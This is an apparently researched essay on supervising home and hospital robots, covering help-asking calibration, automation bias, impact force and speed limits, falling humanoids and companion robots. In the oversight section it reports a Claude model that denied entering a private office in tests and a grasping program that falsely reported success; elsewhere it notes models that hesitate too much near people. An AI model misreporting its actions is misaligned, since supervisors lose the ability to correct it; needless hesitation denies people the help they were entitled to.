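In the kitchen tests, the robot had to interpret instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when one bowl was plastic and the other metal. It chose a correct plan 87 percent of the time when it could ask for help, compared with 62 percent when it never asked. But it completed only 76 percent of the tasks, because the arm sometimes failed to carry out the plan, and the guarantee covers only the choice of plan. In another test, an arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes. It chose correct plans at almost exactly the target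 rate of 75 percent, but needed help at least once in 92 percent of trials.

Such robots could overwhelm a nurse with questions. If ten of them each did twelve tasks an hour and asked her about 67 percent of those tasks, she would get about 80 questions an hour.

### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee assumes that new situations come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. A hospital that calibrates its robot with daytime patients has no guarantee at night, when more patients are confused. The robot may then give one wrong option a high score and act without asking. Even during the day, the guarantee applies only to the average over all situations, so the robot could do very well with routine requests and badly with the few patients who have trouble speaking.

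It also assumes that people answer correctly. Zhou (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested this with AI agents that plan work such as nurses' shifts. Nineteen people played operators who knew facts that were missing from the agent's records. When the agent produced a wrong plan, their replies left out the fact needed to correct it 43 percent of the time. Simulated users did so only 7 percent of the time, so a developer who tests with simulated users may greatly overestimate how much asking helps. The agents also asked poor questions. Four leading models uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the facts that would change the best plan, and 32 to 41 percent of similar facts that would not.

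Later work also questions whether asking is the right response. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that a single confidence score hides different kinds of uncertainty. A robot should ask the patient if it is unsure what she meant, but look again if it is unsure whether the tablet fell into the cup. Allen Ren and colleagues addressed the second kind of uncertainty in *Explore until Confident* (2024), where a robot uses conformal prediction to decide when it has seen enough of a building to answer a question about it.

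KnowNo also counts all mistakes equally. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) argues that a slightly uncertain action may be worth trying if the robot can reverse it, but not if it is irreversible or critical to safety. A designer could therefore use different thresholds for different actions. If a missed dose would be dangerous, lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 would keep all three options in the example, including leaving the tablet by the bed, but the robot would ask more questions.

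### Testing whether a robot's model asks for help

ASIMOV-Agentic, the July 2026 benchmark, tests a robot's planning model, which directs a separate movement model. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the planning model has to do four things:

- refuse tasks that break the robot's operating limits;
- trigger a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close;
- hold back tasks that are impossible, or too unfamiliar for the movement model;
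- ask for human help when an instruction or a scene is unclear.

This covers more than KnowNo, which only chooses between acting and asking. Parada's launch announcement gives no score for asking, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the planning model's data sheet, refers readers to a separate safety report for the results on uncertainty. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, give figures for a related ability, judging how far a task has progressed. A robot that misjudges its progress may not detect that it needs help. The model placed video frames in the correct fifth of the task 57.4 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

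The data sheet also tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work such as healthcare. A hospital therefore could not use it to run the medicine round and rely on the questions it asks to make up for its mistakes.

A model can also be too cautious. *LEASH* (2026) found that some foundation models hesitated too much when real people stood near a real robot, though they worked smoothly in similar simulated scenes. One way to reduce needless questions is to have a separate system enforce clear limits, so that neither the model nor a nurse has to think about them. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) notes that a simple fixed monitor can halt a robot when a person is within half a metre.

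### Approving what the machine suggests

People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they have evidence that it is wrong, and to overlook problems the machine doesn't flag. Psychologists call this automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, some with a computer that warned them of problems. Students with the computer caught 59 percent of the problems it missed, while students without it caught 97 percent of the same problems.

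Experienced supervisors catch more of a machine's errors than inexperienced ones do, but they still miss many. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 percent and 46 percent.

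People also defer to robots in the same room. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 volunteers to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke. All 26 followed the robot when they left, although it had just guided half of them badly.

Automation bias changes the calculation about when a robot should ask. In the earlier example, the robot decided wrongly 10 percent of the time and the nurse 2 percent. A wrong decision caused 50 units of harm, so asking her prevented 4 units. But the 2 percent is her error rate when she judges for herself. Suppose she sees the robot's proposal first and lets 80 percent of its wrong proposals through, much as the least experienced radiologists did. Then 8 percent of decisions still go wrong, and her approval prevents only (0.10 − 0.08) × 50 = 1 unit of harm, which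 justifies the robot waiting one minute for her answer instead of four.

A designer can reduce this bias by having the nurse record her own judgement before the robot shows its proposal. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that designs like this reduced over-reliance on an AI's advice, but people liked them least. KnowNo may also help, since it presents the remaining options instead of a single proposal to approve.

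### Watching and taking over

A supervisor on the loop has to stay alert while nothing happens. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth published tests in which people watched a clock hand for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour. A more reliable robot makes this problem worse, because its supervisor has even less to notice.

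Once a nurse notices a problem, she still needs time to take over from the robot. Most of the evidence on how long this takes comes from driving simulators. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, found that 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when asked to in a non-emergency. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. People react faster in an emergency, but a driver is already sitting at the controls. A nurse at the other end of the ward first has to find out which robot needs her and what it is doing, so she can't be the safeguard for a patient who will reach the stairs in four seconds.

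The supervisor may also be misinformed about what the robot did. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* gives the example of a grasping program that reports success while the cup is still on the shelf, and recommends checking the result with a camera. The Claude model that denied entering a private office in tests by Bhamidipaty and colleagues is more worrying, because a supervisor who relied on its account would have found nothing to correct. Supervisors therefore need a record of the robot's actions that the model cannot write or edit.

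### One person and many robots

Supervision is cheaper if one person can watch several robots. Jacob Crandall, Michael Goodrich and colleagues (2005) estimated how many with the formula

number of robots = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1,

where neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention and interaction time is how long each intervention takes. If a robot can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can manage ten.

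That is an upper limit, because it assumes that the robots ask for help one at a time. If ten robots each needed help a tenth of the time, at random and independently, two or more would need it at once about 26 percent of the time. With five robots, the figure would be about 8 percent.

Robots often need human help at the same time because one event can affect many of them. When a power cut darkened traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. The company explained that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. So many cars asked at once that a backlog formed and added to the congestion. A fire alarm could have the same effect on a hospital's robots when the staff are busiest. Hospitals therefore need to plan for the hour with the most requests, and each robot needs a safe way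 to wait for an answer.

### Supervisors who take the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people with little control over an automated system often take the blame when it fails. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, except that a supervisor who takes the blame protects the technology and the company behind it. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, in which the autopilot disconnected and left confused pilots to fly the plane by hand.

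A later crash fits the argument closely. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and had cut the crew from two people to one. The remaining operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone. Federal investigators named her distraction as the probable cause and criticised Uber's safety culture and supervision of operators. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

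Elish's argument shows that appointing a supervisor can shift blame without adding much safety. Operators can still be at fault, and Vasquez did have a duty to watch the road. But Uber had good reason to expect that a person alone in a car that usually drives itself would stop paying attention. By the tracing condition, the people who chose that arrangement had more control over the risk than Vasquez did.

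### Remote operators in the home

A home has no staff on hand to help a robot, so the help may have to come from a stranger. In October 2025, the company 1X opened orders for Neo, a humanoid robot for the home, at $20,000 or $499 a month. For chores Neo has not learned, the owner can book a session in which a company employee controls it remotely and sees through its cameras. The journalist Joanna Stern, who tried Neo for *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that a person was controlling it during every task she saw. 1X said that operators could connect only with the owner's permission, and that owners could blur people and mark rooms as off limits.

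Remote supervision therefore makes the robot safer and more useful but reduces privacy, and operators see more when the robot can do less alone. The recordings can also leak. In 2022, *MIT Technology Review* reported that contract workers who labelled images to train AI had shared some from test versions of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, including one of a woman on the toilet, in private groups on social media. The manufacturer said the people who had the test machines had agreed to the recording, but they are unlikely to have expected the images to be shared this way.

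The owner's permission also doesn't cover everybody in the house. A visiting nurse, or a grandmother who lives there, may not know that somebody is watching. A light on the robot would alert them, and they should be able to end the session.

Hiding more from the operator protects privacy but can make supervision worse. For example, blurring a patient's face may hide that she is in pain. A better compromise is to send only what the operator needs to answer the question at hand. To check whether a cup contains a tablet, the operator needs one picture of the cup, not a live view of the bedroom.

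### When approval adds safety

Human approval works best when the person is better at the decision than the machine. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone analysed 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, and to lose accuracy when the AI alone was better.

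For the care robot, this favours asking a nurse who knows that the patient always refuses tablets before breakfast and takes them afterwards. Checking that a barcode matches is better left to a scanner, which is more reliable. The nurse also needs time to think and the authority to refuse. If her manager complains whenever she delays the robot, she will soon approve everything.

Approval can become a formality even when the person giving it is highly qualified. *ProPublica* reported in 2023 that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had signed off on rejecting claims that a program had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of the process. Nobody can review a patient's case in about a second, so a doctor who signs off that quickly can be blamed for the decision without having judged the case.

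In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and found that most expected people to do things that the evidence suggests they can't. Green would require agencies to show that a form of oversight works before they rely on it. A hospital could test its oversight the way airports do, where scanners sometimes insert fake images of weapons to see whether staff notice. If a nurse has approved all of a robot's last 2,000 requests, the record doesn't show whether the robot was always right or she had stopped checking. The hospital could find out whether she is still checking by including a few deliberately wrong requests, which the software would block if she approved them.

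## Limits on force, speed and power

A robot that is too light and slow to injure a patient is fairly safe to leave beside her while her nurse is busy elsewhere. Engineers therefore limit what a robot can physically do before they rely on its decision-making software or on human supervision.

### Design first, warnings last

ISO 12100, the general international standard on machine safety, ranks protective measures in three steps. Designers first make the machine itself less dangerous, for example with weaker motors, lighter arms and rounded edges. For the hazards that remain, they then add guards and sensors, such as a fence or a laser scanner that stops the arm when somebody approaches. Warnings and instructions come last.

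The order of these measures depends on how many things have to work for each one to protect people. A light arm stays light even if the software fails. A scanner has to detect the person, and the brakes then have to respond in time. A warning helps only if somebody reads it and acts on it, which a confused patient may not do.

DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, applies the same order of measures to protecting the head and neck. Designers should first flatten and pad surfaces and route the arm away from faces. If a risk remains, they should add guards, which may be transparent, and instructions for the people who work there.

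Electronics can enforce a limit too, if they are reliable enough. DGUV requires functions such as force and speed monitoring to keep working after any single fault, and to meet a grade that allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. When testers measure how hard a robot hits, they must ignore any limit that is not a safety function of this kind, so they would ignore a robot constitution's instruction to move gently. A foundation model that gets one decision in 200 wrong falls far short of the required grade.

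*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) notes that most force-limiting methods assume contact is always possible, so the robot stays slow even when nobody is near. Some researchers instead use sensors to let the robot run fast while people are far away and slow to a force-limited speed as they approach. The robot then depends on its sensors to slow down in time.

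### Brief impacts and clamping

Power and force limiting means designing a robot so that any contact with a person stays below set limits of force and pressure. ISO, the international standards body, published such limits in 2016 in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. The main standard for industrial robots has now absorbed that document, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The limits moved unchanged into an annex of ISO 10218-2:2025, according to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. Under the revised standard, only an application can be called collaborative, not a robot, since an arm that is harmless with a sponge may be dangerous with a knife.

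A robot arm can briefly hit somebody who is able to move away, or it can clamp part of the body against something such as a table or a wall. The force limit for a clamped chest is 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms. A brief impact on the chest may reach 280 newtons, because tissue tolerates a short load better. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the same limits for the back of the hand, 280 newtons for the first half second and 140 after that. The limit is not doubled for brief impacts to the head and face, and DGUV wants designers to prevent any contact with the head.

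Pressure is limited separately from force, because 140 newtons does more damage through a screwdriver tip than through a flat pad. On the breastbone the limit is 120 newtons per square centimetre for clamping and twice that for a brief impact. If an edge touches only half a square centimetre of the breastbone, the force of a brief impact may not exceed 120 newtons.

A robot fails if it exceeds either the force limit or the pressure limit. Zanella and colleagues suggest that doubling the contact area, from one square centimetre to two, lets a robot move twice as fast. That works only while pressure is the stricter limit. On the breastbone, the pressure limit would allow 480 newtons over two square centimetres, but the force limit is still 280 newtons. DGUV applies the force limit to padded robots as well, to protect deeper tissue and to avoid knocking people over.

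Engineers can also disagree about which limit applies. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper that shares the specification's name, found two definitions of clamping in the specification. The first requires only that the body part cannot move freely, while the second also requires the force to last for an extended time. Suppose a robot bumps a patient who has her back to a wall, then withdraws after a tenth of a second. Under the first definition, this is clamping, and the limit would be 140 newtons. Measuring devices usually classify contact by duration alone, which would make the limit 280 newtons.

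### The pain study and the force limits

The pressure limits come from the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure became painful. DGUV explains that each limit is the third quartile of the results. About three quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below that pressure, so a robot that obeys the limits can still cause slight pain.

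The force limits instead come from a DGUV institute, which reviewed 180 published sources and chose values below which even minor injuries should not occur. The doubling for brief impacts also comes from published studies, which mostly supported a factor greater than two.

Behrens and Zimmermann (2021) write in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* that nobody ever verified the existing limits in experiments with people. This is fair for the force limits, but the pressure limits came from tests on the Mainz volunteers, which covered only slow pressing. Behrens's institute, Fraunhofer IFF, has since tested more than 100 people with a pendulum and a pinching device to produce new limits for all 29 points. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues call most of the existing limits preliminary in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically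 Safe Interactions*. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes a plan to put verified limits into ISO 10218-2, but the standard's 2025 edition kept the old numbers.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

The force in a collision peaks within a few hundredths of a second, which leaves little time to react. Engineers therefore convert the force limit into a speed limit for the robot before contact. They model the robot and the body part as two masses, m_R and m_H, with a spring of stiffness k between them to represent the tissue.

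1. The robot moves at speed v towards a person who is standing still. The tissue is most compressed at the moment when both masses move at the same speed, u. Momentum is conserved, so u = m_R v / (m_R + m_H).
2. By that moment, the kinetic energy has fallen from ½ m_R v² to ½ (m_R + m_H) u². The difference works out as ½ μv², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H) is the combined effective mass.
3. The tissue now stores this energy. A spring under a force F stores F² / (2k).
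4. Setting ½ μv² equal to F² / (2k) and solving for v gives

v = F / √(μk).

Zanella and colleagues point out that it makes no difference whether the robot then bounces off, because the tissue has already taken its greatest load. If the person is moving too, v is the speed at which the two approach each other.

The effective mass of a body part includes the mass of whatever moves with it. Under the specification, a robot's effective mass is the mass of its load plus half the mass of its moving parts. A robot with 26 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram load has an effective mass of 15 kilograms.

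### One impact on the chest

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the specification's values for the chest: 140 newtons, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. DGUV lists the same force and stiffness, and doubles the force for a brief impact. For the 15-kilogram robot,

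μ = (40 × 15) / (40 + 15) ≈ 10.9 kg

v = 280 / √(10.9 × 25,000) ≈ 0.54 m/s.

This is less than half of normal walking speed. At the peak, the chest is compressed by about 11 millimetres and stores about 1.6 joules. In the model, that peak comes about 33 milliseconds after first contact, too soon for the exercise robot's SLEEC software to respond.

The same robot gets very different speed limits for other parts of the body:

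| Body part | Force limit, brief impact | Stiffness | Effective mass | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.35 m/s |
| Abdomen | 220 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.67 m/s |
| Chest | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.54 m/s |
| Lower leg | 260 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.30 m/s |
| Face | 65 N (not doubled) | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.13 m/s |

A free hand is light and moves aside easily. The lower leg is given the mass of the whole body, because a standing person cannot pull it away in time. The figure for the face is only a calculated value, since designers are supposed to prevent contact there.

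A trapped hand can't move aside, so Zanella and colleagues recommend treating a clamped body part as infinitely heavy, which makes μ equal to the robot's own effective mass. The speed limit for the hand then falls from 1.35 to 0.26 metres per second, or to 0.13 if the engineer applies the 140-newton limit from the start. DGUV reports that the limits for clamped hands and forearms usually determine how fast a robot may work.

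The half-mass rule is also rough, because a robot's effective mass changes with its posture and the direction of the blow. Zanella and colleagues report that the rule often overestimates the mass, which slows the robot needlessly, but in some postures underestimates it and allows a dangerous speed. If the robot picks up 7 kilograms instead of 2, its speed limit for the chest drops to 0.48 metres per second. Foundation models often misjudge loads, so a sensor should measure them.

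Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that makes the arm respond to a push as if it were lighter, which let it move faster within the same limits in their simulations. But the arm is no longer safe if the controller fails, whereas an arm that is actually light would be.

Because of these uncertainties, DGUV wants engineers to measure the force and pressure unless they already have reliable experience of similar contacts. They run the robot into a fixed gauge fitted with a spring that imitates the body part. Yearly inspections should check whether wear, repairs or a new program have changed the result.

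### Why adult limits do not fit children or frail people

DGUV's guidance excludes household robots. It also assumes a well-run workplace, with good lighting, a floor that isn't slippery, qualified staff, no unsupervised visitors and a way for a trapped person to get free. A living room with a toddler may meet none of these conditions.

The adult values for force and stiffness need replacing when the formula is applied to a child. Changing only the mass raises the speed limit, because a lighter body recoils more easily. If a three-year-old's chest has an effective mass of 10 kilograms instead of 40, μ falls to 6 kilograms and the limit rises from 0.54 to 0.72 metres per second, so the robot could hit a toddler at a higher speed than an adult.

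The recoil is also dangerous. At the moment of greatest compression, the adult is moving backwards at 0.15 metres per second and the child at 0.43, which could easily knock a three-year-old over.

Height makes this worse, because an arm that works just above a table is level with an adult's waist and a toddler's face. DGUV suggests that designers of table-top robots keep large movements low, away from the operator's head, but in a home that could move the danger from the parent to the child.

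Pain is a less reliable warning of injury in older people. The pressure limits are based on the onset of pain because a healthy adult normally feels pain well before being injured. In *Age changes in pain perception* (2017), Stefan Lautenbacher and colleagues pooled dozens of studies and found that older people generally begin to feel pain at a higher intensity than younger people. Their bones are also often weaker. A limit based on when older people report pain could therefore be higher than the one for young workers, when it should be lower. A push that makes a factory worker take one step back may also make a frail person fall and break a hip.

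Behrens and Zimmermann describe the volunteers behind the new Fraunhofer limits as people of working age, so those limits won't settle what contact is safe for a toddler. ISO's draft *Safety of machinery*, on contact with moving machine parts in general, covers the body only up to the shoulders, so it would not help with a toddler's face.

Some data on children exist, but researchers collected them for other purposes. Markus Blankenburg and colleagues (2010), in *Reference values for quantitative sensory testing in children and adolescents*, tested 176 healthy young people and found that six- to eight-year-olds were generally more sensitive to pain than nine- to twelve-year-olds. Toddlers were too young for the study, but crash-test rules cover younger children. The US standard for protecting car occupants allows a dummy's chest to compress by up to 63 millimetres if the dummy represents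 an average man and up to 34 if it represents a three-year-old. But those limits are meant to prevent serious injury in a crash, and researchers derived many of the values for children by scaling data from adults.

A designer can use such figures to estimate how much lower the limits for a child should be, though not to set them precisely. A large safety margin would allow for this uncertainty, but it would slow the robot down. The designer could instead have the robot stop whenever a child comes within reach, but the child's safety would then depend on the robot's perception.

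### When cutting the power makes a robot fall

If someone presses the emergency stop on a robot arm bolted to a table, the brakes lock and the arm stays where it is. People can release the brakes by hand to free anybody who is trapped, and ISO (2025) has a separate clause on moving an industrial robot without drive power. But a two-legged robot can fall if its power is cut, because it stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance.

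Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, put the average humanoid at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms. They warn that a machine of this size could collapse on a pet, a toddler or an older person and trap them underneath. The energy is easy to estimate. If a 60-kilogram robot has its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, a complete fall releases

mass × gravity × height = 60 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 530 joules.

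In the worked example of an impact, the chest stored 1.6 joules. The falling robot releases that much by the time its centre of mass has dropped 3 millimetres. The floor and the robot's joints would absorb a large part of the 530 joules, but if even 1 percent reached a person underneath, it would be more than three times the energy in the chest impact.

If a robot of average height toppled like a rigid pole from a five-degree lean, it would hit the floor in about 1.2 seconds, with its head moving at nearly 7 metres per second. That is too fast for a supervisor to intervene or for a frail person to step aside.

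Designers can give the robot two kinds of stop. The one for most faults would keep the leg motors running long enough for the robot to kneel or sit down, then switch them off. This needs a working battery, computer and legs, so it fails in the breakdowns that are hardest to predict. A heavy wheeled base prevents falls more reliably because it keeps the robot upright without power, but it can't climb stairs.

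### Lighter robots and a draft standard

Some makers of home robots have reduced the mass instead. 1X's Neo weighs about 30 kilograms, and tendons move its joints. Prather and Keller found that 1X and Clone were the only humanoid makers that did not cover their robots in metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic.

Low mass helps a great deal when an arm hits somebody, but less when a robot falls. An arm with an effective mass of 3 kilograms instead of 15 could move at 1.06 metres per second under the same chest limit, about twice as fast. A falling 30-kilogram robot with its centre of mass at 0.9 metres still releases about 265 joules, roughly 170 times the energy in the chest impact. Soft covers spread the load and lower the pressure, but they don't reduce the robot's weight on somebody lying under it.

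ISO is still drafting the standard that would deal with falling robots, ISO 25785-1, which had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, but only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. A humanoid in a home is therefore outside its scope and is covered by separate standards such as ISO 13482.

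Novanta, which is helping to draft the standard, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would put publication around the middle of 2028. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expected in October 2026 that humanoids would start working outside safety cages within 18 months. If both timetables hold, they will do so a few months before the standard is published.

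### The lawsuit against Figure

Figure AI, a Californian company that wants to sell humanoids for the home, is in a dispute over how much attention it paid to these risks. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court on 21 November 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). Ngo (2025), in *Engineer says he was fired*, quotes Gruendel's warning to executives that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull."

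*‘Skull-Cracking Force’* reports Gruendel's allegation in the complaint that the Figure 02 robot, in impact tests, produced more than twenty times the force at which people begin to feel pain. For the forehead, where the limit is 130 newtons, that would be more than 2,600 newtons. The complaint also describes a malfunctioning robot that narrowly missed an employee and punched a gash about 6 millimetres deep in a steel refrigerator. Gruendel also alleges that Figure dropped work on certifying the emergency stop, and that it removed a physical safety feature because an engineer "did not like the aesthetic."

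Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, and called the allegations "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court." According to the complaint, the company had given him a raise and a good review weeks before dismissing him, and cited a change in business direction when it let him go. Gruendel had publicly praised Figure's approach to safety in June 2025, which is in tension with the complaint, though employees rarely criticise their employers in public.

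A high force in a test does not by itself show that a robot is unsafe. A factory machine that carries heavy parts needs strength, and a fence can keep people away from it. A home has no such fence, so the maker has to limit the robot's force and speed through its design or safety functions. If the allegations are true, Figure weakened the measures that should come first. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) reports that Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, now promises robots that can work for hours in unfamiliar homes.

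### Harms that no force limit prevents

Limits on force, speed and power do not prevent the harm a robot can do while moving slowly and gently. It can hand a patient the wrong pill with less than one newton of force, serve soup that is too hot, unlock the front door for a stranger or give a toddler a knife. Prather and Keller also list misplaced trust and surveillance among the risks of humanoids.

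A robot can also do harm by using too little force. A patient who weighs 70 kilograms pulls down with almost 690 newtons when her legs give way, while the limit for sustained force on the back and shoulders is 210 newtons. A robot holding her at a single point of contact would have to exceed that limit or let her fall. It could spread her weight over several large pads, but its designers would need limits meant for lifting people instead of bumping into them. Prather and Keller say that the current standards for collaborative robots do not cover holding a person, for example to help her out of bed.

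The order of design, guards and warnings still works for the pill. A pharmacist can load the drawer with only one patient's tablets for one round, so the robot can't mix them up with another patient's. A scanner can then compare the barcode on the packet with the one on the patient's wristband and keep the drawer locked if they don't match. The scanner also needs the current prescription, because the barcodes would still match after a doctor had cancelled the drug. The label comes last, for a patient who can read it.

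## Protecting children, older people and other vulnerable users

A robot can also harm people without touching them. It can mislead them about what it is, record what they do at home, or keep them emotionally attached to it for its maker's profit. These risks are greatest for vulnerable users, people who are less able than a typical adult to withstand, notice, understand or refuse what a robot does. Physical frailty is only one kind of vulnerability. A strong man with dementia is easier to deceive than a frail woman of sound mind, even though a bump is less likely to injure him.

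### The Sharkeys' argument

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist, and Amanda Sharkey made the best-known case for caution. Their *Granny and the robots* (2012) lists six concerns about robots in elder care: less human contact, feeling like an object, loss of privacy, loss of liberty, deception that infantilises adults, and uncertainty about when an older person should control the robot. The argument about human contact runs roughly as follows:

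1. Older people need contact with other people to stay well.
2. Much of that contact comes with practical help.
3. If robots provide the practical help, relatives and care homes have less reason to send a person.
4. Robots may therefore leave older people more isolated, even if they do every task well.

The second premise is plausible. *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults* (2025) gives the example of a friend who drops off a prescription and stays to chat about television or family news. The third is less certain, because it depends on what people do with the time they save. A nurse who no longer fetches tablets could sit with residents, or the care home could employ fewer nurses. No rule in the robot's software can determine which happens, so the constraint has to apply to the home, which could record how long staff spend with each resident before and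 after the robot arrives.

The Sharkeys think that care robots, if introduced with careful guidelines, could make older people less dependent and give them more chances to meet others.

The Sharkeys are more worried about children. In *The crying shame of robot nannies* (2010), they argue that young children need a carer who responds to them with understanding, that a robot can only appear to do so, and that a child left with one for most of the day could suffer lasting emotional harm. Testing this would be unethical, so they rely on research into attachment and neglect. Joanna Bryson replied in *Why robot nannies probably won't do much psychological damage* (2010). They disagree partly about how long a child would spend with the robot. An hour with a robot while a parent cooks is more like an hour of television than like neglect, and the Sharkeys' evidence applies mainly to children left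 with a robot almost all the time.

### Whether a companion robot deceives

Robert Sparrow's *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002) argues that a robot pet can greatly benefit its owner only if she mistakes it for something that cares about her. Sparrow considers that mistake bad in itself, even if it makes her happy, and concludes that building robots that encourage it is unethical.

Knowing that something is a robot doesn't stop people from crediting it with feelings. This weakens the reply that people can enjoy a robot without being fooled, as they can cry at a film. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Factors*, point out that a human-like body and movements lead people to expect understanding that the robot may not have. Peter Kahn and colleagues (2012) had 90 children and teenagers play with Robovie, which they all knew was a robot, until an experimenter put it in a closet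 while it protested. Most of them said afterwards that Robovie had feelings, and just over half said it was wrong to put it in the closet.

Another reply is that deception requires intent. The Sharkeys answered in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2021) that a robot's appearance can mislead people whatever its designers intended, and that what matters is the harm, such as people trusting the robot with decisions it can't make.

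John Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of robot deception. A robot may say something false about the world, give signs of a feeling it lacks, or hide something it can do. Danaher thinks hidden abilities are the most serious. For example, a robot might close its eyes while its camera keeps recording. This case is also the easiest to prevent, because a designer can wire the eyelids to the camera's power supply.

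### Trials with people who have dementia

There is little reason to accept these risks unless companion robots do some good. The most studied companion robot is PARO, a furry robot modelled on a baby seal, which moves its head and flippers and responds to touch and sound. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of PARO with 415 residents who had dementia, in 28 Australian care homes. The researchers randomly assigned each home to provide PARO, a PARO with its robotic features disabled, or usual care. Residents given either version of PARO had unguided 15-minute sessions three times a week for ten weeks.

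The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Moyle and colleagues count 0.2 as small, 0.6 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Outcome after ten weeks | PARO compared with disabled PARO | PARO compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at it | 0.61 | Not compared |
| Talking to it | 0.29 | Not compared |
| Pleasure | No clear difference | 0.20 |
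| Less agitation, on video | No clear difference | 0.12 |
| Less agitation, rated by staff | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The video analysis compared behaviour in the 15 minutes before a session with behaviour during it, while the staff rated behaviour over two weeks. The seal may therefore calm people slightly while they hold it, without changing how they behave the rest of the time.

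The trial found no clear difference in mood or agitation between the disabled seal and the working robot, though the disabled seal held residents' attention less well. This bears on Sparrow's argument, because if much of the comfort comes from holding something soft, a person can have it without believing that the thing is alive. The result also weakens the case for buying the working robot.

Other studies are more favourable. *Increasing efficiency and well-being*, a review of care devices, found two studies in which PARO reduced the need for psychiatric medication. This matters because the drugs doctors commonly prescribe for these symptoms have known side effects. But PARO may be less helpful for the residents who most need calming. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes an analysis in which people with milder impairment and agitation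 benefited more. The researchers who did that analysis advised against using PARO with highly agitated people.

### Trials with lonely people

In *Wired for companionship*, Mehrabi and Ghezelbash (2025) combined 19 studies of social robots and loneliness, with 1,083 older participants. On average, the robots reduced loneliness by 0.59 standard deviations. Only eight studies had a control group, and their results varied so much that the true average effect could be anywhere from almost zero to very large. The researchers also found signs that small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. None of the studies that stated their length lasted more than 12 weeks, so nobody knows whether the benefit continues after the novelty wears off.

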